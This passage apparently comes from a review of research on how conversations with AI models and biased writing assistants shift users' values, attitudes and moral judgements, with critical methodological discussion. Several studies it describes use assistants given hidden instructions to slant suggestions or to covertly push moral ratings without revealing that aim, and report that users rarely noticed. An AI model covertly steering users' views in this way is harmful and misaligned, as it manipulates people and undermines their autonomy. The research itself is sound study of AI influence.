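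Bernard and colleagues studied whether giving reasons also protects a value. Participants wrote reasons for or against equality, read an essay attacking it, and then argued back. Afterwards, they considered equality more important than a control group did (*d* = 0.57). This was true even of those who had first written reasons against equality, though they too had finished by defending it. In a second experiment, reading a list of 20 ready-made reasons before the attack also had a positive effect. Reasons can apparently support a value whether people write or read them, so these experiments do not show that writing has an effect that reading lacks.

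Writing or thinking about a value can also leave its importance unchanged. Blankenship and colleagues asked people to recall a time when they had felt either confident or doubtful about the value of freedom. This affected how sure they were of their opinion of freedom, but not how favourable that opinion was. Many messages to an assistant are closer to this task than to a persuasive essay, because users often describe what happened to them without arguing for anything.

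### Stating the same view many times

Users often put forward views they already hold, perhaps dozens of times over several months, but few ask an assistant to help them argue against their own convictions. Research by Briñol, McCaslin and Petty suggested that arguing for one's own view may strengthen it. For this reason, Vaidis and colleagues had one group write about a neutral topic, where Croyle and Cooper had used a group that wrote in favour of its own side.

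Downing, Judd and Brauer reported in 1992 that repeatedly expressing an attitude makes it more extreme. Three years later, Brauer, Judd and Gliner extended the finding to group discussions, where people's opinions became more extreme the more often they had stated them. If this holds for conversations with an assistant, a user who complains every evening about their partner's caution could become more critical of it even if the assistant never agrees.

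This could happen in at least two ways. People may think of a new reason each time they state a view, and so persuade themselves further. Or the view may come to mind faster with practice and so feel more certain. The difference matters for assistants because a follow-up question such as "What makes you say that?" prompts users for new reasons, while a user who only repeats a complaint may not produce any. These experiments date from before psychologists began registering their plans in advance. The effect of choice looked well established at the time but failed in a much larger test, so the effect of repetition needs a test of that size too.

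The experiments on repetition concern attitudes rather than values. Bardi and Goodwin's model predicts that gradual, repeated influence is more likely to change values permanently, but experiments on values have rarely lasted long enough to test this. The longest exposure in the review by Russo and colleagues was a simulated space mission in which four people spent 180 days in a sealed habitat. Power became less important to them and benevolence more important. But the sample was very small, and adapting to confinement could have changed their priorities regardless of what they said to one another.

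## Ten minutes with an assistant told to stay neutral

Unlike the students who wrote essays in favour of higher fees, people who consult an assistant usually have no assigned side to defend, and they get a reply to every message. Rahman and colleagues tested whether this more ordinary kind of conversation changes people's value priorities. They asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on three dilemmas. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it with an assistant instructed not to steer them.

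### Advising three strangers

In each of three rounds, participants read a dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a values questionnaire. Rahman and colleagues chose the dilemmas from 3,000 real requests for advice that Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had collected from Reddit for *Knowing But Not Doing*. In all three, a person's own aims conflict with obligations to others. One is the job offer in another city. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away, but pays half the household's rent and does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

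Only the second round involved AI. Fifty people each talked with GPT-5.4 (a model from the ChatGPT family), Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Participants saw the model described only as an AI assistant and "thinking partner". The researchers instructed it to help participants reason without recommending an action, advocating any value or settling the dilemma. Every conversation began with the same prewritten message asking for the main considerations, so participants could not reveal at the outset which way they leaned. They then typed whatever they liked, and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

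The other fifty people, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen. The researchers had compiled it from the output of the same three models. It restated the facts and considerations already in the dilemma, and participants could not reply to it. All 200 people knew the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, but not that it was tracking their values.

### Scoring personal focus

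People who answer the same 57 portraits three times within half an hour may repeat the answers they remember. The researchers therefore split the PVQ-RR into three forms of 19 portraits, with one portrait per value, and gave each participant a different form in each round. The portraits quoted in *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* include a woman who finds it important to form her own views and a man who wants society to protect the weak. One portrait is not enough to measure a value reliably, so Rahman and colleagues analysed only the four larger groups of values.

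In a preliminary study, 100 people answered all 57 portraits. Their scores on each short form correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with their scores on the whole questionnaire. But average scores for openness to change and self-enhancement differed between forms by up to 0.37 points, about the size of the effect in the main experiment. The researchers therefore rotated the forms so that each group of participants had the same mix in every round.

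The researchers turned ratings into priorities by subtracting each person's average rating from their scores, a step called mean-centring. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives figures for 121 people who answered a shorter questionnaire. They rated hedonism 4.31 on average, well above the middle of the six-point scale, but they rated most other values higher, so its centred score was −0.12. Self-direction averaged 4.86, for a centred score of +0.42.

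The main outcome was a single score for personal focus:

Personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

The multipliers are the numbers of portraits in each group, so the formula subtracts the average of the ten social portraits from the average of the seven personal ones. A result of zero means equal weight on both groups. Face and humility, the two values on the borders between groups, count only towards the person's overall average.

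The table shows an invented participant who rates each of the three self-enhancement portraits one step higher after the conversation and changes nothing else.

| | Portraits | Rating before | Rating after | Centred before | Centred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4 | 4.75 | 4.75 | +0.75 | +0.59 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | 3.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 | −0.16 |
| Conservation | 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
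| Self-transcendence | 5 | 4.60 | 4.60 | +0.60 | +0.44 |
| Face and humility | 2 | 2.50 | 2.50 | −1.50 | −1.66 |
| Average of all 19 | 19 | 4.00 | 4.16 | 0 | 0 |

Before the conversation, the personal portraits average (4 × 4.75 + 3 × 3.00) ÷ 7 = 4.00 and the social ones (5 × 4.00 + 5 × 4.60) ÷ 10 = 4.30, so personal focus is −0.30. Afterwards the personal average is 4.43 and personal focus is +0.13, a rise of 0.43. The centred columns give the same result, because centring subtracts the same number from both averages. But centring does affect the scores for the separate groups. The self-transcendence score drops from 0.60 to 0.44, although this person's answers about other people did not change.

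### A shift that had faded by the next task

In the first round, all four groups of participants leaned slightly towards social values, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second round, the three groups that had talked with an assistant leaned towards personal values, with average scores above zero. The table compares their change with the control group's.

| Assistant | Extra shift towards personal focus (scale points) | Effect size (*d*) | Typical length of first reply (words) |
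|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 | 151 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 | 191 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 | 87 |

All three shifts remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The assistants did not differ reliably from one another, and participants who received more words did not shift more.

These effects are about as large as those in the experiments Russo and colleagues reviewed, in which researchers tried to change people's values. Here the assistant's instructions named no value and forbade advocacy, but people's values still shifted.

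The shift did not last. By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08. Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that the assistants changed only the priorities active during one judgement, not the lasting order of people's values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects still present after two weeks, but its chatbot was told to change people's moral judgements.

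However, the gap closed partly because the control group's scores rose by 0.11 points between the second and third rounds, while the talkers' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The control group had been moving slowly towards personal focus throughout, without talking to an assistant. This might come from answering similar questions three times, or from a self-effect of writing the advice, which every group did.

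A small lasting effect is also possible. The precision that Rahman and colleagues report suggests a margin of error of about a quarter of a point for each comparison with the control group, so they could easily have missed a remaining shift of 0.2 points. The third round also used a new dilemma, so the change of subject could explain the fading as much as the passage of time. Someone who returns to the same job offer the next evening might again have the same considerations foremost in mind.

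### More ambition, much the same concern for others

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, the group of values that covers achievement and power. Its centred score rose 0.54 to 0.59 points more among people who talked with the assistant than in the control group. Centred self-transcendence fell, which could suggest that ten minutes with an assistant made people care less about others.

The raw ratings don't support that reading. The talkers' ratings of the self-transcendence portraits fell by only 0.01 to 0.20 points, depending on the assistant, while their average rating of all portraits rose by 0.07 to 0.26. As with the invented participant, subtracting a higher average made a nearly unchanged rating look like a decline. People reported caring more about success and power than before, but caring about others roughly as much.

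Rahman and colleagues compare the result to a magnet deflecting a compass needle, because the four groups of values appeared to rotate together around Schwartz's circle. This comparison is based on the centred scores. In the raw ratings, the change looks more like a rise on one side of the circle than a rotation of all four groups.

Participants can cross zero without putting themselves first, because the personal half of the score includes openness to change, which has more to do with independence and new experiences than with getting ahead of others. The invented participant crosses zero but still rates self-transcendence above self-enhancement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 107 of the 121 people also rated self-transcendence higher.

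The published figures don't show which part of self-enhancement rose. Each form has only three portraits for self-enhancement, one about achievement and two about power, and the researchers did not analyse them separately. The rise could reflect a stronger desire to do well at work or a stronger desire to control other people, which are very different changes.

### Different people, different advice

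Participants who move in the same direction do not necessarily become more alike. If everyone becomes a little more ambitious, the least ambitious person can still be the least ambitious. To check whether participants had become more alike, Rahman and colleagues measured how far each person's profile of four scores was from their group's average profile.

These distances had not shrunk reliably right after the conversations. By the third round, they had shrunk by 8% to 22% among people who had the conversations and grown by 12% in the control group. They shrank because people distinguished less sharply between their important and unimportant values. The researchers found no sign that people were converging on the same ranking, although they note that a study of this size can miss a change in spread. It is unclear why the distinctions weakened only after the average shift had faded.

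Participants' advice did not become more alike either, but it did resemble their conversations with the assistant. Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's advice with the replies that person had received and with replies the same model had given someone else about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's content words that also appeared in the replies was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the participant's own conversation, and the advice was also closer in meaning to those replies. The longest run of shared content words averaged fewer than two, so participants were not copying out sentences.

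This resemblance may not show that participants took up the assistant's language, because some of the shared words may have come from the participants. Suppose a participant types that the partner will "resent" the move, the assistant repeats the word, and the participant then uses it in the advice. The comparison would count "resent" as a word shared with the assistant, although the participant introduced it. Comparing the advice with a stranger's conversation does not rule this out, because that conversation lacks the participant's own messages. The amount of shared language also did not explain which participants shifted towards personal focus.

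Rahman and colleagues did not score which choice the advice recommended. The experiment therefore shows that people described themselves differently after the conversation, but not whether they became more likely to tell the stranger to take the job.

Participants' opinions of the assistant poorly predicted how far they shifted. Their average ratings were above the midpoint on all seven measures, which included trust, likeability and the quality of its answers. Together, these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people shifted, which is no more than chance could produce. The control group liked its fixed text nearly as much.

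In the experiments with Armin, by contrast, students who trusted their listener showed more bias in memory. If a sense of shared reality caused the shift in values here, trust should have mattered too. But the lack of a link with trust is only weak evidence against shared reality, because Armin had a known opinion and these assistants were told not to express one. A change score based on two different short questionnaires is also a noisy measure of one person, which makes any link with trust hard to find. The result is a better reason to doubt that satisfied users would notice such a shift.

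### Why the shift was towards personal aims

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift in users' values comes from the models. In earlier tests, commercial models' answers resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. People in these countries tend to give more weight to autonomy, achievement and personal interests, so users may have moved towards the values reflected in the assistants' answers.

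However, most available tests find that models play down the values that rose. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-RR to four models available in 2023 and compared their answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. All four models rated achievement and power less important than people did, and universalism more important. Rahman and colleagues correctly cite this study as evidence that models differ from people, but the difference is in the wrong direction to explain a rise in self-enhancement.

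Newer models give similar answers. The ten that Huang and colleagues tested ranked self-direction, universalism and benevolence highest and gave little importance to power and achievement. A questionnaire may be a poor guide to how a model handles a real dilemma, but in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also tested ten models on concrete conflicts. Compared with the models' questionnaire answers, the relative priority of power fell in nine of them and that of benevolence rose in all ten.

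One study points the other way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They sorted the respondents into five types and matched each model to the closest type. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the advice experiment, was closest to the type with high scores for stimulation, power and self-direction. The match is loose, because most of the models were further from every country's respondents than any two countries were from each other. Still, results differ enough between methods that the models' own values can't be ruled out as a cause.

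The topics the assistants raised may matter more than the values they express on a questionnaire, since even a model that rates benevolence highly can dwell on someone's career. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that emphasis can affect a choice even when the facts stay the same. Each of 336 people discussed US defence spending with one of three chatbots, which all gave the same budget information. Two of the chatbots framed that information in terms of particular values, and their users changed their spending preferences relative to users of the neutral one.

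Unlike the thinking partners, though, those two chatbots had a direction in which to push users. To support the same explanation here, someone would need to measure how much of the replies dealt with personal considerations and how much with social ones. Rahman and colleagues compared the wording of the replies with the advice but did not report this measure.

Another possible explanation is the way the dilemmas were written. In all three, the person asking for help wants something for themselves but faces competing claims from other people, and participants read the story in that person's own words. Talking it through for longer may lead people to take the storyteller's side, whoever or whatever they talk to. If the storyteller had been the partner who didn't want to move, the same conversation might have brought loyalty to mind instead of ambition. The dilemmas and the main score both concern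 personal versus social aims, so the experiment was well placed to detect this kind of shift but provides little evidence about conversations on other subjects, such as a conflict between tradition and tolerance.

### What the conversation added

Unlike the control group, the talkers received live replies and wrote messages. They also spent longer on the task. The second round took them between 12.4 and 13.7 minutes, compared with 9.1 minutes for the control group, a typical difference of 3.7 minutes. Spending longer thinking about someone's career might make achievement more prominent even without an assistant. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time and reflection.

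The content differed too, because the live assistants could raise new considerations, while the control text deliberately added none to those in the dilemma. If an assistant pointed out that promotions rarely come twice, that point alone could have influenced a participant, and it might have had the same effect on a control participant who read it in a fixed text. The experiment therefore does not establish that conversation had an effect beyond that of reading the extra considerations.

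Participants' own writing may also have influenced them, which would be a self-effect. They typically sent five messages, in which they may have weighed the options, defended a choice or described a similar situation of their own. In the essay experiments, a few minutes of writing for one side changed attitudes slightly. But in this study, every participant who wrote messages also got replies, so the results can't separate the effect of the user's words from the effect of the assistant's.

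One comparison gives weak evidence that the shift came from the assistant's replies rather than the participants' own messages. Replies from the same model were much alike from one participant to the next, with an average similarity of about 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the same content. The participants' messages were far more varied, at 0.49 to 0.56. A shift that most people share is easier to attribute to what their conversations had in common. But participants' messages can differ in wording and still mostly take the storyteller's side, and long texts on one subject tend to resemble each other more than short ones do.

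No participants talked with a human, either. A friend who asked good questions for ten minutes might have produced the same shift, which would mean that it came from talking a problem over rather than from AI. A group with human partners would have shown whether the assistant contributed anything a person would not, and a group that wrote down their thoughts without getting replies would have helped isolate the effect of writing.

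The effect on people's own decisions is also uncertain. Rahman and colleagues used strangers' problems so that everyone would face the same conflict, and they expect that a personal dilemma could lead to longer conversations, more disclosure and a stronger effect. But the effect might also be weaker, because people know far more about their own lives than they can learn about a stranger's from a page of text.

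## Assistants built to favour one side

The thinking partners in the advice experiment had instructions not to steer anyone. Other teams have tested directed assistants, which have instructions to move users towards a position or to reason from one. These experiments give an idea of how far an assistant can move people when it favours one side. In two of them, researchers retested people after two weeks and reported that the change had lasted, whereas the neutral assistants' effect had faded by the next task.

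### Suggestions that enter the user's own text

Many email programs and word processors suggest how to continue a sentence. When a user accepts a suggestion, the AI's words become part of what the user tells other people. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether biased suggestions also change the user's opinions. In the experiment, 1,506 US adults wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, the opinions of people who saw suggestions were closer to their tool's position than those of people who wrote without help, with effect sizes of 0.22 for the favourable tool and 0.19 for the critical one.

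Most people did much of the writing themselves, accepting no suggestion in 63% of their sentences on average. To find out how the slant got into their thinking, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar tool, while replaying each person's writing session on screen. When the writers stopped to think, a suggestion appeared within a second or two, and they checked whether they agreed with it instead of working out what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others took a general claim from the tool and added examples from their own lives, and some who rejected a suggestion wrote a reply to it. They felt in control because they could delete anything, but they could not choose which ideas the tool offered.

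Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, was associated with about four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in one's own words. These figures probably exaggerate the tool's influence, because it continued whatever the user had typed, so someone who started a sentence about loneliness was likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable, and it also suggests that the tool influenced what people wrote about. People with the critical tool devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable tool wrote more about connecting with others around the world.

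In these sessions, persuasion and self-effect are hard to separate because the tool supplies a claim and the user adds the reasons and examples that make it convincing. People may also accept an AI's wording as their own opinion without adding much. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI model turned each view into a paragraph. When asked to edit the paragraphs until they reflected their opinions, participants changed only 23% of them, usually slightly. Some paragraphs may have needed no correction, but a user who is only roughly satisfied has little reason to rewrite fluent text.

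### Writing with the tool or reading its arguments

Neither the 2023 experiment nor the essay experiments on tuition fees could show whether people changed their minds because of what they wrote or because they had read new arguments. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others tried to find out in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in March 2026. Their two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

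In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. One group wrote unaided. A second group got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which had instructions to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but got no suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to hide its purpose.

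People who wrote with the slanted tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the unaided group, on a scale from 1 to 5. The essays on tuition fees moved students' views by about the same number of points on a nine-point scale, so the slanted tool's effect was about twice as large relative to its scale. The difference may be due more to the topics than to AI, since students have a personal reason to keep their view of fees.

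The tool also shifted people's views more than the list of arguments did. This is some of the most direct evidence so far that taking part in the writing has an effect beyond that of reading. It does not isolate that effect, though, because the two groups also read under different conditions. People saw the list once, before the essay, and could skim it, while the suggestions kept appearing just when the writer was looking for something to say. A closer comparison would use a tool that displayed the same arguments beside the essay at the same moments, without fitting them to the user's sentence.

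About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes shifted too. Because they chose not to accept anything, they may differ from the control group in other ways. However, in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the tool accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, the people who accepted nothing probably started out further from the tool's view, which would make the shift harder to detect. The interviews suggest the shift could happen because a writer can reject a sentence and still pursue its idea.

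### When people know about the slant

In the second experiment, 1,097 participants gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view" and the tool continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the tool moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while people who wrote unaided did not change.

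Williams-Ceci and her co-authors told some participants beforehand that the tool was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither disclosure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". About three quarters of the participants given the tool called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

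A warning may fail here because the essay contains users' own sentences and examples, and they may no longer know which ideas came from the tool. But recognising a slant does not seem to protect people in ordinary chatbot conversations either, where it is obvious who wrote what. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked with a liberal, a conservative or a neutral chatbot without being told that it might be biased. Petrova (2025) reports in *Just a few chats with a biased AI* that about half of those with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and they were swayed just as much as those who did not. People who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less.

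One task in that experiment comes close to a conflict between values. Participants played a mayor dividing a budget between public safety, education, welfare and services for veterans, so more for one meant less for another. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education and gave more to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked with the liberal one moved money from public safety to education and welfare. The biased chatbots used persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority no more often than the neutral one, but they framed the choice differently, with the conservative one stressing security and the liberal one fairness.

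Still, the mayors may have changed their beliefs about crime rather than how much they cared about security. Fisher and colleagues also measured the budgets only right after the conversation. An experiment on values needs to measure people's choices across many situations and test them again later.

### How to separate rules from consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two assistants from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One, called rule-based here, reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The other, called consequence-based here, reasoned from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall result.

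Researchers often measure these leanings with dilemmas in which harming someone prevents a greater harm. In one, townspeople are hiding from soldiers who will kill them if they hear a baby cry, and the only way to silence the baby is to smother it. If someone rejects smothering the baby, researchers can't tell from that answer alone whether the person strongly opposes killing or cares little about how many people survive.

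A method called process dissociation gets around this by pairing each dilemma with a version in which the harm achieves much less. Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni (2017), in *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*, explain the procedure. In the second version of the baby dilemma, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour. Someone who goes by consequences should accept the harm in the first version and reject it in the second. Someone who goes by rules should reject it in both. With ten dilemmas in two versions each, researchers can calculate two scores:

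Consequence score = share of harm rejected when it achieves too little − share of harm rejected when it prevents something worse

Rule score = share of harm rejected when it prevents something worse ÷ (1 − consequence score)

The first formula measures how much a person's verdicts change when the stakes change. The second measures how often the person rejects the harm in the remaining cases, where consequences do not decide the verdict. The table shows two invented people who would look identical if researchers used only the usual kind of dilemma.

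| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects harm that prevents something worse | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Rejects harm that achieves too little | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Consequence score | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Rule score | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 |

Person A has both leanings, and they conflict in the hard cases. Person B often accepts harm even when it isn't worth it, and scores lower on both. The two scores are largely independent. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) cites an analysis of 40 studies in which the scores correlated at only 0.10.

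The scores describe patterns in people's verdicts. *Social class and moral judgment* points out that a person's verdicts can fit a principle the person doesn't hold. Ludwig and colleagues consider the rule score the harder one to interpret, because a high score can come from conscious belief in a rule or from a gut aversion to doing harm.

### Two weeks after discussing twenty dilemmas

In the first of Lyu and colleagues' two experiments, 124 people judged all 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each one with one of the two assistants and gave a verdict after each discussion. The discussions came to about 49 exchanges per person. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone again. The table gives the average scores on a scale where the standard deviation is roughly one point, so the numbers differ from those for the invented people.

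| Assistant | Score | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Consequence | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence-based | Rule | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequence-based | Consequence | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each assistant raised the score that matched its own reasoning and had no reliable effect on the other score. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 on the rule score and 0.98 on the consequence score. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, which are still medium to large. The study had no group without an assistant, but any effect of repeated testing should be the same in both groups and so should not affect the differences between them.

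The results give little support to Lyu and colleagues' suggestion that the consequence-based leaning lasts better. They base it on the fact that only the rule score fell reliably between the second and third tests. But the rule score kept about 72% of its initial rise and the consequence score about 81%, a small difference for groups of about 60 people.

The meaning of the lasting difference is less certain, because people judged the same dilemmas every time. Someone who concluded that smothering the baby is wrong could remember that conclusion two weeks later and give the same answer without having changed any principle. The scores right after the discussions mainly show that people accepted an assistant's reasoning about the case they had just discussed, which people do readily. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their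 verdict on a well-known dilemma after an AI model argued against it.

Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit the role of memory and interpret the result as internalisation. Few people could recite 20 separate verdicts after two weeks, but they might not need to, because the rule-based assistant rejects the harm every time, and that rule is easy to remember and apply. A person who applies it may sincerely hold it, or may only have learned to answer this questionnaire that way. New dilemmas at the final test would have ruled out memory of particular cases. Dilemmas of another kind, such as whether to break a promise to help a stranger, would have been better still, because a general principle should apply to them too.

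### From dilemmas to policies

The second experiment tested whether the effect spreads to other subjects. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 people in the United States to one of the two assistants or to a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with the control group, the assistants again changed the scores in the expected directions. The rule-based assistant raised the rule score (*d* = 0.77) and this time also lowered the consequence score (−0.75). The consequence-based assistant raised the consequence score (0.67).

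Everyone then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, which the assistants had not discussed. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. Through its effect on the rule score, the rule-based assistant lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest estimated drop in agreement was 0.52 points, for a policy guaranteeing free choice on abortion, and most of the others were between 0.2 and 0.45 points. The consequence-based assistant had no reliable effect of this kind on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, since people who weigh a policy's costs and benefits can disagree about what they are.

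These effects are indirect, and researchers estimate them in two steps. The first step, the assistant's effect on the rule score, rests on random assignment. The second step, the link between the rule score and the policy ratings, is a correlation, because nobody can assign people a rule score at random. Strict people may dislike these policies for another reason, such as religious belief, in which case raising someone's rule score would not necessarily change their vote. Comparing the groups' policy ratings directly would give firmer evidence than the indirect effects that Lyu and colleagues emphasise.

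Agreement fell for compulsory vaccination, firearm restrictions, legal euthanasia, government surveillance and the torture of terrorists. No single political outlook opposes all of these policies, and someone reasoning from moral rules might well favour some of them, but each would be new. Lyu and colleagues expected the rule-based assistant to make people wary of endorsing any change that might do wrong. However, rejecting the harm in the dilemmas also means doing nothing, and *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* mentions research that treats a general preference for inaction as a separate influence on such verdicts. The assistant may have made people more cautious, or simply readier to answer "no", without making them more committed to moral rules. Asking half of the participants about abolishing existing policies would help to distinguish these explanations.

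Even so, the answers to the policy questions are the best evidence in either experiment that the influence went beyond the cases people had discussed, because participants could not have been repeating remembered verdicts. But they answered these questions in the same session as the dilemmas, so it is unknown whether this wider effect lasts. The first experiment tested for a lasting effect, but not for a lasting effect beyond the cases discussed.

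### High ratings pushed down, low ratings pushed up

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked about everyday wrongdoing rather than matters of life and death. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, and 47 of them answered again two weeks later. Participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

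After rating an act, each participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the participant and chatbot discussed the act itself. The chatbot had instructions to make the participant more lenient if the first rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5, and never to reveal this aim or ask for a new rating. For the other four acts, the control condition, the chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

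The paper gives the effect size for the two-week change towards strictness as 2.069 in one place and 2.269 in another, so the ratings are a better guide. Only 26 of the 47 people had rated any of the discussed acts low enough for the chatbot to push them towards strictness.

| Acts | People | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
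| Control acts, same people | 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control acts, same people | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues' tests found no reliable difference between the ratings after the chat and those two weeks later, although they write that the effects grew stronger over that time. In the lenient direction, ratings of the control acts also fell, so the difference in change between discussed and control acts was 0.47 points both times.

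A more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed to lower high ratings and raise low ones, and ratings can move in those directions without any chatbot. A person's rating of an act depends partly on their lasting opinion and partly on passing influences, such as mood or how they pictured the scene. These influences are more likely to have raised an unusually high rating than lowered it, so the person's next rating tends to be lower. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

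How much regression to the mean would move the ratings depends on how closely the two sets of ratings correlate. Suppose, for illustration, that ratings of the same act two weeks apart correlate at 0.7 and are equally spread out. Ratings that start 2 points above average would then be expected to fall by 0.6, to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points above it. The observed fall was 0.67, from a starting point roughly 2 points above the control average. Under the same assumption, the low ratings would rise by about 0.7 points, roughly half the observed 1.48. Regression could therefore explain most of the lasting change towards leniency, but probably not all of the change towards strictness.

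The steady control ratings in the table do not answer this objection. They combine high and low ratings, so their average starts near the middle of the scale, and falls in the high ratings would largely cancel out rises in the low ones. To address this, Teng and colleagues split the control acts in their supplement into those rated above 5 and those rated below 5. Over the few minutes of the chat, neither set of control ratings changed reliably, while ratings of the discussed acts moved in the direction the chatbot promoted. This is a fair comparison, and it makes regression an unlikely explanation for the immediate effect.

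The check on the lasting effect is weaker. It compares ratings after the chat with ratings two weeks later and leaves out the original ones. Over those two weeks, ratings fell reliably for the control acts that people had rated above 5, while ratings of the discussed acts stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that persuasion lasted independently of regression to the mean. But the same pattern would appear if both sets of ratings were going to fall anyway and the chatbot only made the fall happen sooner for the discussed acts. To rule this out, the study would need to show that ratings of discussed acts fell further than those of similarly rated control acts between the first rating and the last, and the supplement does not report that comparison. For the low ratings, the two-week comparison was not statistically significant. A simpler design would avoid the problem by randomly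 assigning the chatbot to argue for strictness or leniency, regardless of the first rating.

What participants said may also have contributed to the immediate effect. The chatbot was instructed to have them restate the event in their own words, ask for the reasons behind their rating and end each turn with a question, much like the tasks in which people persuade themselves. Because the control conversations were about other subjects, the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from the chatbot's arguments rather than from five minutes of reconsidering the act aloud. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants did not notice the manipulation. They may be right, but people can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still find it convincing.

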